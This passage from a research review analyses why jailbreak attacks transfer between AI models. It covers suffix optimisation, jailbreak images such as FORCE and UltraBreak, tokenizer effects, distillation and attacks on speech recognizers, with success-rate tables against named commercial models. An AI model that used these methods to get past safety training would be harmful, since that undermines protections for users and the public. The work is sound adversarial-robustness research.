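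Another problem is that the continuous stand-in can pass the language model vectors that lie between tokens, which no real image produces. For one type of image, success on the attacked model fell from 70% to 0% when the researchers restored the real tokenizer. Soft prompts often lose their effect in the same way when an attacker rounds them to the nearest words. A fair test of transfer therefore needs images that still work through the real tokenizer. An image of the type that fell to 0% would fail on any Chameleon model that used the real tokenizer, even an exact copy of the source, so its failure on the 30B model would not be evidence about transfer.

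Chameleon therefore gives moderate evidence that discreteness alone does not make attacks transfer. The audio-language models that read discrete tokens also support this, since attacks transferred to them about as well as to the others. These results do not contradict the explanation based on the number of choices, because a Chameleon image still gives the attacker far more choices than a suffix does.

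### Different tokens for the same picture

An image's tokens can also change far more than a request's words can without changing the content. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, attacked several image tokenizers by pushing the vectors computed just before rounding as far as possible from their original values. For one tokenizer, which describes an image with 128 tokens, even attacks that failed to change the image's classification replaced about 125 of them. Replacing nearly every word of a request would normally destroy its meaning, but a picture evidently has many token sequences that a model treats as equivalent. An attacker can choose among these sequences, and another model may not respond to the chosen one in the same way.

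Rounding gave little protection to a vision-language model built with the tokenizer UniTok. Changes of at most 2 on the 0-to-255 color scale reduced the model's average accuracy on three sets of questions from 66.9% to 10.0%.

The researchers also made two kinds of targeted attack, which affect the tokens differently. The first worked like the attacks on CLIP but targeted the tokenizer instead of the encoder. In the examples shown, the vision-language model described the picture the attacker had chosen. Any other model with the same tokenizer would receive the same misleading tokens, so this attack should transfer to it.

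The second kind of attack optimized the image against the complete system and could make the vision-language model write a fixed harmful sentence. In a related classification test, the researchers turned the attacked tokens back into pictures. Pictures from the first kind of attack had shifted toward the target image, and the classifier still mislabeled them. Those from the second kind looked like the originals, and the classifier labeled them correctly. The second attack had apparently used details of the tokens that hardly affect what the picture shows. Such an attack would probably work on only one model, although Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not test the images on others.

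### Changing the size of the attack

Varying the suffix length tests more directly whether the number of choices affects transfer, because the attack stays discrete while the number of choices changes. Nurlanov and colleagues found that suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the source model, Llama 2, but that suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred much better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini. With Llama 2's vocabulary, 5 tokens amount to about 75 bits and 60 tokens to about 900. This is what we would expect if extra choices let the search exploit peculiarities of the source model. But longer suffixes may also transfer worse simply because more gibberish confuses other models, as the three joined suffixes seem to have confused GPT-4.

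A large space of choices doesn't prevent transfer, since adversarial images can transfer between image classifiers. The table gives upper limits on the number of choices an attacker has, assuming 16 bits for each number in a soft prompt.

| Attack | Bits, at most | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 20-token suffix | 346 | From none to nearly complete |
| Image tokens in Chameleon | 13,312 | None to the 30B model |
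| Noise on a CIFAR-10 photograph | 24,576 | Nearly complete between copies of one classifier |
| Noise of up to 16 color steps, 224 × 224 pixels | 760,000 | Often high with a good search |
| Soft prompt, 80 vectors of 4,096 numbers | 5.2 million | Almost none between independent models |
| Jailbreak image, 512 × 512 pixels | 6.3 million | Almost none, except between close relatives |

Noise optimized on classifiers transfers far better than images optimized on Chameleon, though it should transfer worse if the number of choices alone decided transfer. Gupta and colleagues optimized noise on one, three, five or seven copies of their small classifier, and the number of copies made no apparent difference to transfer. Even when the search used only one copy, it must have found something that the copies had in common. A large search space leaves room for solutions that work on only one model, but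 its size doesn't determine whether the search finds one of those.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude from their conjecture that constraining the image or improving the search may improve transfer more than adding source models. The successful attacks on CLIP, which use random crops, are consistent with this, though they have a different goal.

Experiments on Chameleon could help separate the effect of the number of choices an attacker has from the effect of the input type. With full access to the 7B model, a researcher could use the same search to optimize 20 image tokens and 1,000 text tokens directly, then test both on a less restrictive target than the 30B model. If the number of choices is what matters, the image tokens should transfer better than the text. If text has some other advantage, it might still transfer better.

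### When tokenizers split the same string differently

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* attributes text transfer to a shared tokenizer. Models in the same family often share one, but models from different families share only the input string. One tokenizer might split "tokenization" into "token" and "ization", and another into "tok", "en" and "ization", so the two models receive different tokens.

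Nurlanov and colleagues compared six tokenizers and found that an average of 49% of one tokenizer's vocabulary also appeared in another's. The overlap depends on the direction because vocabularies differ in size. Qwen's contains 60% of Llama 2's tokens, while Llama 2's contains only 11% of Qwen's. Overlap was higher for the suffixes themselves, probably because they contained many common word pieces. When two tokenizers split the same suffix, an average of 81% of the tokens from one also appeared in the other's output. But the same suffixes came to about 20 tokens with Llama 2's tokenizer and 27 with Baichuan2's.

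If matching tokens mattered for transfer, suffixes should work better on targets whose tokenizer splits them the way the source's does. The next table compares this token overlap with success rates for suffixes optimized on one model. Vicuna uses Llama 2's tokenizer, so the two have the same overlap with each target.

| Source | Tokens shared with GPT, % | GPT-3.5, % | GPT-4 Turbo, % | Tokens shared with Gemini, % | Gemini Pro 1.5, % |
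|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 86 | 51.2 | 9.8 | 88 | 4.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86 | 68.3 | 14.6 | 88 | 31.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 100 | 70.7 | 9.8 | 80 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 51.2 | 14.6 | 80 | 22.0 |

Overlap in tokenization does not predict success here. Llama 3 splits the suffixes almost exactly as the GPT models do, but suffixes from Llama 3 did no better on the GPT models than those from Llama 2. The most and least successful source models on Gemini have the same tokenizer. The percentages are consistent with a test of 41 requests, so the differences on GPT-4 Turbo would be only two requests, but those on Gemini are larger.

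Nurlanov and colleagues nevertheless regard optimization across different tokenizers as the main reason for their high transfer rates. Adding Qwen to the source models Llama 2 and Vicuna raised the rates on GPT-3.5 and Gemini, but not on GPT-4 Turbo. The GPT-4 Turbo rate rose only when Llama 3 replaced Llama 2, which lowered the rates on GPT-3.5 and Gemini. Tokenizers also split suffixes optimized on several models only slightly more consistently than suffixes optimized on one (84% against 81%), so the choice of source models could explain the gains equally well.

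One earlier result suggests that tokenizers matter more, but it has another possible explanation. In *Efficient LLM-Jailbreaking via Multimodal-LLM Jailbreak* (2024), the attack starts as vectors and is then converted into text. When the conversion used Llama 2's tokenizer, the text never succeeded on ChatGLM-6B, which has a different tokenizer. When it used ChatGLM's own tokenizer, the success rate rose considerably. The paper attributes this to matching tokenizers, which it says align the two models' embeddings. But nothing in Gupta and colleagues' comparison of independently trained models suggests that a shared vocabulary would be enough to align them. Changing the tokenizer also changed the text that the attack produced, so the second version may simply have been a more effective attack.

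*Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) describes an attack that leaves the text of a harmful request unchanged and searches for an unusual way to divide it into tokens. The paper compares this attack on Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 with the standard division of the same request and with suffix attacks. Someone who can only type into a chat window cannot use the attack, because the tokenizer always applies its standard division.

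The same idea could show how much tokenization matters for suffixes. A researcher could give the source model the same suffix twice, first split into its usual tokens and then split as another model family's tokenizer would split it, using only tokens that both vocabularies contain. If the suffix still worked with the second split, the difference in tokenization could hardly explain why it fails on the other family's models.

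## Overfitting to the source model and misleading gradients

Apart from the number of choices, part of the difference between text and images could come from how researchers search for attacks. Misleading gradients could cause the search to miss attacks that exist, which would make attacks look weak even on the source model. Or the search could overfit to the source model by relying on details that don't affect other models, which would make an attack strong on the source model but weak elsewhere.

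### Obfuscated gradients

Researchers first studied misleading gradients in defenses for image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term obfuscated gradients for defenses that leave an attacker without useful gradients even though adversarial inputs still exist. They distinguish three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defense rounds its input and small changes have no effect. Stochastic gradients vary between runs because the defense adds randomness. Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use after a very long chain of computation.

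"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defenses from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Its new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

They also list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack beats an attack that takes many steps.
- Random sampling finds adversarial inputs that the gradient search missed.
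- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.
- Allowing changes of any size does not raise it to 100%.
- Attacks made without the model's gradients beat attacks made with them.

Transfer attacks can reveal the last of these. An attacker can always ignore the gradients, so having them should never weaken an attack. If noise made on another model works better than noise made on the model itself, the model is vulnerable and its gradients don't show it. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defense may have obfuscated gradients without showing any of the signs.

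Schaeffer and colleagues optimized images that jailbroke every model they attacked directly, so the gradients were good enough to find working attacks, but the images failed on other models. Obfuscated gradients in the target model can't explain this failure, because the attacker sends the target a finished image and never uses its gradients.

### Searches that pass through a discrete step

Misleading gradients are a bigger problem for text, where the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of swapping a token. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) measured how often text attacks of the time failed on tests with known solutions. To build the tests, they tried up to a million token sequences in front of Wikipedia passages and recorded cases where one made GPT-2 produce a very unlikely next token. For instance, GPT-2 nearly always writes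 "Obama" after "Barack", but an earlier opening bracket can make it write a closing bracket instead.

The better of two gradient-guided attacks solved 11.1% of the tests, and 30.6% when allowed ten times as many tokens. The other solved 3.1% and 9.5%. But images optimized by the same researchers made four vision-language models produce the chosen toxic phrase every time. A failed text attack was therefore weak evidence that a model was robust, though the tests did not include GCG, which appeared later that year.

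This weakness makes text attacks look less effective than they could be, which distorts comparisons with image attacks but cannot explain why text transfers better. A better text search would probably widen the gap in transfer.

Images can have the same problem when a model converts them into tokens. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) searched for jailbreak images using a continuous stand-in for Chameleon's tokenizer. When the same model used its real tokenizer, the success rate of even their more durable type of image fell from 71.3% to 47.5%. Athalye and colleagues had recommended using such a stand-in only to compute gradients, and running the real system to compute the output.

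### Sharp minima

A model overfits if it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. Similarly, a transfer attack overfits if it works on the source models but fails on the target. Saying that a failed attack overfitted only restates that it failed to transfer, unless a measurement on the source model predicts the failure. One possible predictor is sharpness, which is how quickly the loss rises when the input or the model changes slightly.

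Suppose one feature of an image, *x*, determines the loss. On the source model, the loss is ½*kx*², where *k* is the sharpness, and the search finds the minimum at *x* = 0. The target has a loss of the same shape, but its minimum is a distance *s* away, so the finished attack has a loss there of

½*ks*².

If *s* = 0.1, a sharp minimum with *k* = 100 gives a loss of 0.5, and a flat one with *k* = 1 gives 0.005. Since the loss is −log *p*, these losses correspond to a 61% and a 99.5% chance of the compliant answer. If *s* = 3, even the flat minimum gives a loss of 4.5, or a chance of about 1%, so flatness helps only when the models differ slightly.

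For image classifiers, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) found that searching for flat optima improved transfer, although little theory explained why. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) later proved a bound on how badly an attack can do on a target model. The bound depends on the attack's performance and sharpness on the source models, and on how much the source and target models differ.

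Text attacks can overfit too. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) studies attacks that alter both an image and its caption, and reports that pushing the text part too far overfits to the source model.

### Early layers and fine detail

In *FORCE* (2025, CVPR 2026), Lin, Paren and colleagues looked for signs of overfitting in jailbreak images made on LLaVA 1.5. The loss was nearly zero at the finished image, but changing the pixels by 0.03 in the direction that raised the loss fastest broke the attack. So did changing the model's weights by 0.0002.

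The researchers then mixed the internal features of a jailbreak image with those of an ordinary image, one layer at a time. At layer 31, the attack still worked when 60% of the mixture came from the jailbreak image, but at layer 11 it needed more than 90%. Blending two different jailbreak images preserved their effect at late layers but not at early ones. Lin and colleagues conclude that the attacks depend on early-layer features specific to the source model. However, a change at an early layer passes through more of the network before it reaches the output, so some of this sensitivity might appear with any input.

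They also split the images into frequency bands, from low frequencies, which carry broad shapes, to high frequencies, which carry detail that varies from one pixel to the next. Early in the search, removing low frequencies weakened the attack most. After 750 steps, removing the third-highest of ten bands was enough to break it. In a separate test, a search restricted to low frequencies reached a loss of 0.363 after 900 steps, while one restricted to high frequencies reached 0.081. Changing fine detail is evidently an easier way to lower the source model's loss, at least in a long search.

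FORCE, the proposed method, makes the search favor images whose neighbors also work, with the most weight on early layers. It also weakens frequency bands that have more influence than the next lower band. The table compares FORCE with ordinary gradient descent on 100 harmful requests. In the last two columns, a request counts as broken if any of 100 images breaks it.

| Target | Ordinary, one image, % | FORCE, one image, % | Ordinary, 100 images, % | FORCE, 100 images, % |
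|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 | 26 | 26 | 61 | 69 |
| InstructBLIP | 53 | 55 | 84 | 92 |
| Idefics3 | 36 | 42 | 53 | 64 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

With one image, FORCE breaks at most six more requests than the ordinary search. The reported 70% average improvement on commercial models is relative, and for these requests it reflects differences of zero or one request. The high success rates on the first three targets are also hard to interpret without knowing how often unattacked requests succeed in the same number of tries.

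On Idefics3, correcting the layers alone raised the rate with 100 images from 53% to 55%, correcting the frequencies alone raised it to 59%, and doing both raised it to 64%. But an older method from image classification, which only applies random transformations to the image during the search, came within four points of FORCE on all five open targets. Much of the gain may therefore come from making the search less exact in almost any way.

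Sharpness also predicts transfer less well than the first measurements suggest. When Lin and colleagues added random noise as strong as the attack to FORCE images, the success rate on Idefics3 fell only from 64% to 62% or 63%. The differences between a source model and a target model seem to be more systematic than random noise.

Adversarial text does not always transfer better than adversarial images. GCG suffixes optimized on Mistral 7B succeeded on 53% of requests on InstructBLIP and 34% on Idefics3, well below either kind of image in the 100-image test. They did better than the images on LLaVA 1.6 (74%) and Llama 3.2 Vision (13%). Related language models explain some of this, since the LLaVA 1.6 version in the test uses Mistral, like the suffixes' source model, and InstructBLIP uses Vicuna, like the images' source model.

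Zhang and colleagues report far more transfer with FORCE. Images they optimized on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 66.1% of the time on InternVL3.5 and 74.6% on Gemma 3. Plain requests succeeded about 5% of the time on those two models. The rate on Gemma 3 was slightly higher than the 72.5% on the source model. The requests, the judge and all the models differ from those in the original tests, so it is unclear why transfer was so much higher.

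A jailbreak image may also lie in a narrow valley of low loss rather than at an isolated minimum. Zhang and colleagues took two jailbreak images made independently on Qwen3-VL-8B and blended them in varying proportions. The loss rose to 5.26 near the middle, and only 12 of 21 blends worked. But they also found a curved path between the two images along which all 21 sampled images worked. An attacker can move a long way along such a valley without learning which part of it works on other models. Zhang and colleagues used data from the target models to choose the part.

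### An objective tied to exact words

Most searches for adversarial text reward strings that make the source model begin its response with one prepared opening, although a model could comply in many other ways. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guiding not Forcing* that requiring a fixed opening limits the transfer of text attacks. One model may naturally begin with a heading and another with a numbered step, so a string that forces the source model to use unnatural wording may depend on how that model tends to respond.

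They relaxed the requirement by including in the prompt a readable instruction for how to begin the response, and by counting only the first few tokens of that opening in the loss. The table shows success rates on 200 requests for strings optimized on Llama 3 8B.

| Search | Llama 3 8B (source), % | Average of seven other models, % |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted GCG | 31.5 | 18.4 |
| Only the first tokens count | 25.8 | 14.1 |
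| Instruction in the prompt | 51.0 | 44.8 |
| Both changes | 85.2 | 50.3 |

The success rate on the source model more than doubled, so some of Llama 3's apparent resistance came from the objective. But most of the gain in transfer came from adding the instruction, which every target could read. The instruction probably doesn't work alone, because a similar one raised success on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by only about five points in the 2023 tests. Testing the new instruction without an optimized string would show how much each part contributes.

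Optimizing for an exact target wording may hurt transfer more for image attacks because an image can be tuned to produce that wording almost perfectly. Even after GCG had jailbroken Llama 3, its loss stayed well above the range of 0.04 to 0.24 that is normal for the model's own answers. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, ordinary gradient descent on an image reduced the loss to 0.007. Text search might therefore overfit less because it is worse at lowering the loss, much as stopping training early limits overfitting in a model. Researchers could test this by comparing the transfer of images and suffixes that have the same loss on the source model.

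### UltraBreak

Cui and colleagues designed UltraBreak to prevent overfitting during the search. It optimizes one image for all requests on a single source model, Qwen2-VL-7B. At each step, it rotates, scales and moves the image at random, so the pattern has to work in many positions. It also limits extreme pixel values and penalizes abrupt differences between neighboring pixels.

The loss rewards meaning instead of exact words. At each position *t* in the answer, the source model gives every token *v* a probability *p*ₜ(*v*). The method averages the tokens' embeddings *e*(*v*) using these probabilities,

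*m*ₜ = Σ *p*ₜ(*v*) *e*(*v*),

and compares the result with *g*ₜ, a weighted mix of the embeddings of the prepared answer's remaining tokens:

loss = average over *t* of [1 − cos(*m*ₜ, *g*ₜ)].

The model can lower this loss by using a similar word or by skipping ahead, for example by starting a list immediately. Cui and colleagues plotted the loss around their images and found it much smoother than the usual loss. This smoothness is weaker evidence of a flat minimum than it seems, because a loss that averages over many words would look smoother anyway.

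UltraBreak also changes the accompanying text to request a list of steps and tell the model to open with a set phrase. The next table shows average success rates on models other than the source.

| Test | Models | Plain request, % | UltraBreak, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | Five open | 40.57 | 71.05 |
| AdvBench | Five open | 5.96 | 52.19 |
| MM-SafetyBench | Five open | 35.10 | 58.50 |
| Mixed subset | Three commercial | 20.00 | 32.26 |

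On average, two older gradient-based methods did little or no better than plain requests on the other open models, as Schaeffer and colleagues also found. One of them, which optimizes an image and a suffix together, succeeded on 97.8% of SafeBench requests with the source model but only 20.0% with the others. FigStep's readable images, which need no gradients, transferred nearly as well as UltraBreak on SafeBench, averaging 66.5%. UltraBreak also beat plain requests when StrongREJECT was the judge, raising the AdvBench score from 0.02 to 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.02 to 0.55 on Qwen-VL.

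The gain on commercial models is much smaller, and the three tested were small or older: GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. In a separate test, the attack succeeded 26% of the time on GPT-5, compared with 24% for plain requests, and 20% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 30%. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the small size of their source model. In their experiments, larger source models produced images that transferred better, but none of those models had more than 7 billion parameters.

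### What the image adds to the instructions

The added instructions could account for some of UltraBreak's success, since any model can read them. Cui and colleagues therefore tested the instructions without the image, and images made with parts of the method removed. They ran these tests on the source model and four others.

The image added little on LLaVA 1.6, one of the four models. The instructions alone succeeded on 92.1% of SafeBench requests and 91.2% of AdvBench requests, and adding the image changed these rates to 88.3% and 92.9%. LLaVA 1.6 also raises the published averages for every version of the attack, so the next table averages only the other three models, Qwen-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V.

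| Input | SafeBench, source, % | SafeBench, three others, % | AdvBench, source, % | AdvBench, three others, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 18.4 | 27.7 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Instructions only | 15.9 | 23.7 | 10.2 | 4.3 |
| Image without constraints | 89.8 | 41.4 | 63.3 | 13.1 |
| Image optimized for exact words | 72.4 | 45.8 | 57.7 | 23.9 |
| Full UltraBreak | 81.6 | 66.4 | 72.7 | 45.9 |

On these three models, adding the image raises the success rate by about 42 points over the instructions alone on both tests. The method's constraints (transformations, pixel limits and smoothing) and its looser loss both matter. On SafeBench, the image made without the constraints had the highest success rate on the source model and the lowest of the three images on the other models, as expected if it overfit to the source. On AdvBench, the full method had the highest success rate even on the source,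 so there the constraints and the looser loss also helped the search find an effective image for that model.

The image's contribution is less certain on GLM-4.1V. The instructions alone cut its SafeBench rate from 46.0% to 7.6%, perhaps because they made the request look more suspicious. Even the image without constraints brought the rate back to 47.6%, and the full method reached 66.0%. Any picture may therefore provide part of the image's apparent gain. Pairing the same instructions with an ordinary photograph would test this.

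Cui and colleagues also tried three different opening phrases on GLM-4.1V, and the success rate stayed between 66% and 72%. They conclude that the attack does not depend on the particular prompt. But all three versions told the model how to begin, so the image may still need such an instruction.

These results are the best evidence that the search causes part of the difference between text and images. Cui and colleagues kept the source model, the targets and the instructions the same, and changing only the search more than tripled the success rate on AdvBench. They did not test the Prismatic models, so it is still unknown how much the search explains the earlier failures. The two-stage model would be an especially useful target, because even images optimized on eight closely related models failed on it.

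### Letter-like shapes

Without constraints, the optimized image looks like noise. When the search applies random transformations to the image, shapes resembling letters appear, and smoothing makes them clearer. Cui and colleagues think these shapes help the attack transfer because developers train vision-language models to read text in pictures. The constraints may therefore improve transfer by producing shapes that many models recognize, just as they recognize the legible words in FigStep.

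However, clearer shapes did not always help. Moderate smoothing raised the success rate on Qwen-VL from 61.3% to 77.8%, but the rate on GLM-4.1V was highest without smoothing, at 70.5%. Random transformations alone may produce enough structure, or the letters may be a side effect of a search that avoids fine detail.

It is also unclear whether the models read the shapes as text. Researchers could ask several models to transcribe the image, then replace the shapes with clean letters spelling the transcribed text. If the clean version worked equally well, UltraBreak would have produced a readable instruction. If the clean version failed, the original image would have to contain some other pattern that these models all respond to.

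## Shared training data and distillation

An attack transfers only if the target model shares the weakness it exploits, however good the search that found it. Shared training data may cause shared weaknesses. Developers train language models on overlapping web text, and they often fine-tune one model on answers generated by another. They train projectors for images and sound separately, on much smaller datasets. If shared data does cause shared weaknesses, text attacks should transfer better than attacks that depend on a projector.

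The first hint that shared training data helps attacks transfer came from the 2023 tests, where suffixes optimized on Vicuna alone worked far better on GPT models than on Claude. Vicuna's developers had fine-tuned a Llama model on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, so it might have picked up some of ChatGPT's weaknesses. But OpenAI and Anthropic also gave their models different safety training, and Claude may have been harder to attack. Google's PaLM 2 doesn't fit the data explanation well, because Vicuna suffixes worked on it almost as often as on the GPT models.

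### Similar models, similar jailbreaks

Angell and colleagues tested the broader idea that jailbreaks transfer between similar models. They used 20 open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The jailbreaks came from a fixed benchmark of 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests. Most of the strategies are readable, such as personas and appeals to authority. Others use ciphers, and two add ready-made GCG suffixes. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a judge scored the roughly two million answers.

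To measure similarity, the researchers gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded one vector per prompt, from a layer 80% of the way through the model. They then linked each prompt to its 100 nearest neighbors, the prompts with the closest vectors. If *G* and *G*′ are the two models' sets of links,

similarity = |*G* ∩ *G*′| / |*G* ∪ *G*′|,

which is the number of links found in both models divided by the number found in at least one.

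In an example with four prompts, A to D, each prompt is linked only to its nearest neighbor. The first model gives A→B, B→A, C→D and D→C, and the second gives A→B, B→A, C→A and D→C. Three links appear in both models and five appear in at least one, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Like centered kernel alignment, this measure ignores rotations. A score of 0.5 means that about 67 of a prompt's 100 neighbors are the same in both models. Few pairs scored above 0.5.

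The researchers measured transfer by how well a jailbreak's average score on one model (the source) predicts whether it succeeds on another (the target). Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that works on the target scored higher on the source than a randomly chosen one that fails. A value of 0.5 means the source's scores predict success no better than chance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. Twenty models form 380 ordered pairs, but the researchers averaged the two directions, leaving 190 distinct results.

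No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer by this measure. Dissimilar pairs varied widely, and some had strong transfer. The relationship between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, so this result is based on 15 pairs.

Model families could explain much of this pattern. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) noted that pairs from different families had lower similarity, and that models in one family may share training data or learn from each other's outputs. They may also share safety training, and the correlation isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

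A listener at the talk pointed out that a model would represent harmless prompts almost identically just before and just after refusal training, yet refuse very differently. Angell accepted that such cases could exist but argued that harmless prompts are a harder test, so a correlation found with them is stronger evidence. Llama 2 Chat may be such a case, since it resists suffixes from Vicuna even though the two share a base model. The revised paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, attributes transfer to shared representations rather than to quirks of safety training, but the Llama example suggests that safety training can still block it.

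### Training the source on the target's answers

To test whether similarity between models causes attacks to transfer, Angell and colleagues made source models more similar to their targets through distillation, which here means fine-tuning the source model on answers written by the target. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen 2.5 14B on answers from Gemma 2 27B. Each target answered 52,000 harmless instructions and no harmful ones. Fine-tuning on harmless data tends to weaken refusals, so the researchers added 5,120 refusals to the training data, which the source model had written before fine-tuning.

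Similarity rose quickly and leveled off within a single pass through the data. Between Gemma and Qwen it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means they went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbors to sharing about 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Distillation between two Llama models changed their similarity very little, perhaps because they already had so much in common.

The researchers then took the benchmark jailbreaks that were strong on the source model and averaged their best scores on the target. This average rose during distillation for all three pairs of models. In the talk, Angell called the gain a little marginal, though it was larger for the pair with the largest models.

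This first result is weaker than it sounds, because distillation changed neither the benchmark's prompts nor the target, so no prompt worked better on the target than before. Distillation only changed which prompts counted as strong jailbreaks. For example, a persona prompt called AIM originally had an average score of almost 0.9 on Qwen 2.5 7B, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted it. After training on Llama's harmless answers, Qwen resisted AIM much better. Many AIM prompts would then drop out of the strong set, which would raise the average score of the remaining prompts on Llama. The distilled Qwen therefore predicted better which prompts work on Llama, which is useful to an attacker.

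In a second test, the researchers optimized new GCG suffixes on each source model before and after distillation. Suffixes from the distilled models transferred better in all three pairs, regardless of the minimum attack strength required on the source model. The paper plots these gains but doesn't give figures. In the talk, Angell described them as marginal for the smallest models and as a relative increase of around 50% or more for the larger ones, which would raise a rate of 10% to 15%.

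The suffix test supports the explanation for Vicuna, since training a source model on another model's harmless answers can evidently make suffixes transfer better to that other model. The test covers only three pairs, with one training run each. A useful control would train the same source model on a third model's answers, to check whether transfer improves mainly toward the model that produced the answers.

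### Models fine-tuned from the same release

Distillation trains a model on another model's answers, while fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights. *One Leak Away* reports tests on 40 fine-tuned models, made by training each of eight released chat models separately on five ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and coding. The paper calls the released models pretrained, but they had already been through safety training. The table shows average success rates for GCG suffixes on 100 harmful requests. In the last two columns, a suffix counted as successful only if it worked on both its source model and the fine-tuned model.

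| Released model | Optimized on the fine-tuned model itself, % | Optimized on the released model, % | Optimized on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4 | 24.4 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8 | 12.4 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8 | 17.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 48.4 | 17.8 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.0 | 30.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0 | 24.4 | 9.8 |
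| Baichuan2 7B | 70.2 | 39.6 | 21.8 |

Suffixes made on the released model succeeded about a third to just over half as often as those made on the fine-tuned model itself. Fine-tuning weakens refusals, so some of these requests might have succeeded without any suffix. But that can't explain why, in most rows, success depended so much on which model the suffix was made on.

In the two Llama 2 rows, starting from the same weights apparently helped transfer far more than training on the same data. Meta pretrained the 7B and 13B versions on the same data, and the five fine-tuning tasks were the same for both. Yet suffixes from Llama 2 7B and Vicuna succeeded 40.2% of the time on models fine-tuned from the 7B version and 0.6% of the time on those fine-tuned from the 13B version. The 13B models were not immune, since suffixes optimized directly on them succeeded 29.6% of the time.

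The paper's own attack, Probe-Guided Projection, transfers much better. The attacker fine-tunes the released model on other tasks, trains classifiers to recognize which jailbreaks still work after fine-tuning, and uses those classifiers to guide the search for a suffix. Average success on the fine-tuned models ranged from 62.6% to 89.0%. Further training with human feedback lowered the rates by only 5 to 13 percentage points. When the attacker started from an unrelated released model, success rates were usually lower but often still above 60%, so attacks can transfer without shared weights.

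The paper also describes a defense that changes a released model's weights without changing its outputs. Before fine-tuning, the developer secretly reorders the neurons in some layers and rescales parts of others so that the changes cancel out. Jailbreak success rates on models fine-tuned from the altered weights fell by about two-thirds to three-quarters, for example from 69.6% to 18.2% for Llama 2 7B. The altered model initially answers every prompt just as the original does, so the same jailbreaks work on both, and the protection can arise only during fine-tuning. Reordering neurons should not affect fine-tuning, but rescaling weights can, because it changes the effect of a training step of a given size. Two models with the same training history and initial behavior can evidently end up with different weaknesses.

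### Recognizers pretrained on unlabeled speech

An ordinary speech recognizer learns only from recordings with transcripts. With self-supervised pretraining, a recognizer first learns from unlabeled recordings, typically by predicting hidden parts of the sound, and developers then fine-tune it on transcribed speech. Language models learn in a similar way, since predicting the next token requires no labels.

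Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, optimized recordings to make speech recognizers transcribe a chosen sentence. After allowing for errors, 39% to 52% of the words transferred between two recognizers fine-tuned from the same self-supervised encoder, Wav2Vec2, compared with 14% between two ordinary recognizers that also shared an encoder.

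In a later, larger study, *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) altered 85 recordings of English sentences by adding noise with about a thousandth of the speech's energy. They optimized the noise on two self-supervised recognizers together and used a third to choose the best version. The table shows scores for ten of the twelve other recognizers they tested. The score is 1 minus the word error rate against the attacker's target sentence, with a minimum of 0.

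| Target | Unlabeled speech used in pretraining | Score, % |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT XLarge | Audiobooks, 60,000 hours | 80.9 |
| Data2Vec Large | Audiobooks, 960 hours | 66.0 |
| Wav2Vec2 Base | Audiobooks, 960 hours | 55.7 |
| Wav2Vec2 Large | Audiobooks, 960 hours | 50.7 |
| UniSpeech-SAT Base | Audiobooks, 960 hours | 50.4 |
| WavLM Base | Audiobooks and two other collections | 21.7 |
| Wav2Vec2 Large | Common Voice | 19.7 |
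| M-CTC Large | None | 7.5 |
| Speech2Text | None | 7.3 |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | None | 6.5 |

Both source models had learned from the 60,000 hours of audiobooks. With one exception, transfer was high for models pretrained on these audiobooks, lower for models pretrained on something else and close to zero for models without self-supervised pretraining, which suggests that transfer depends on shared data. The exception was WavLM. Its pretraining data included the same audiobooks, but attacks transferred to it hardly better than to the model that had learned only from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. WavLM's training method, which teaches it to remove noise, may have made it more resistant.

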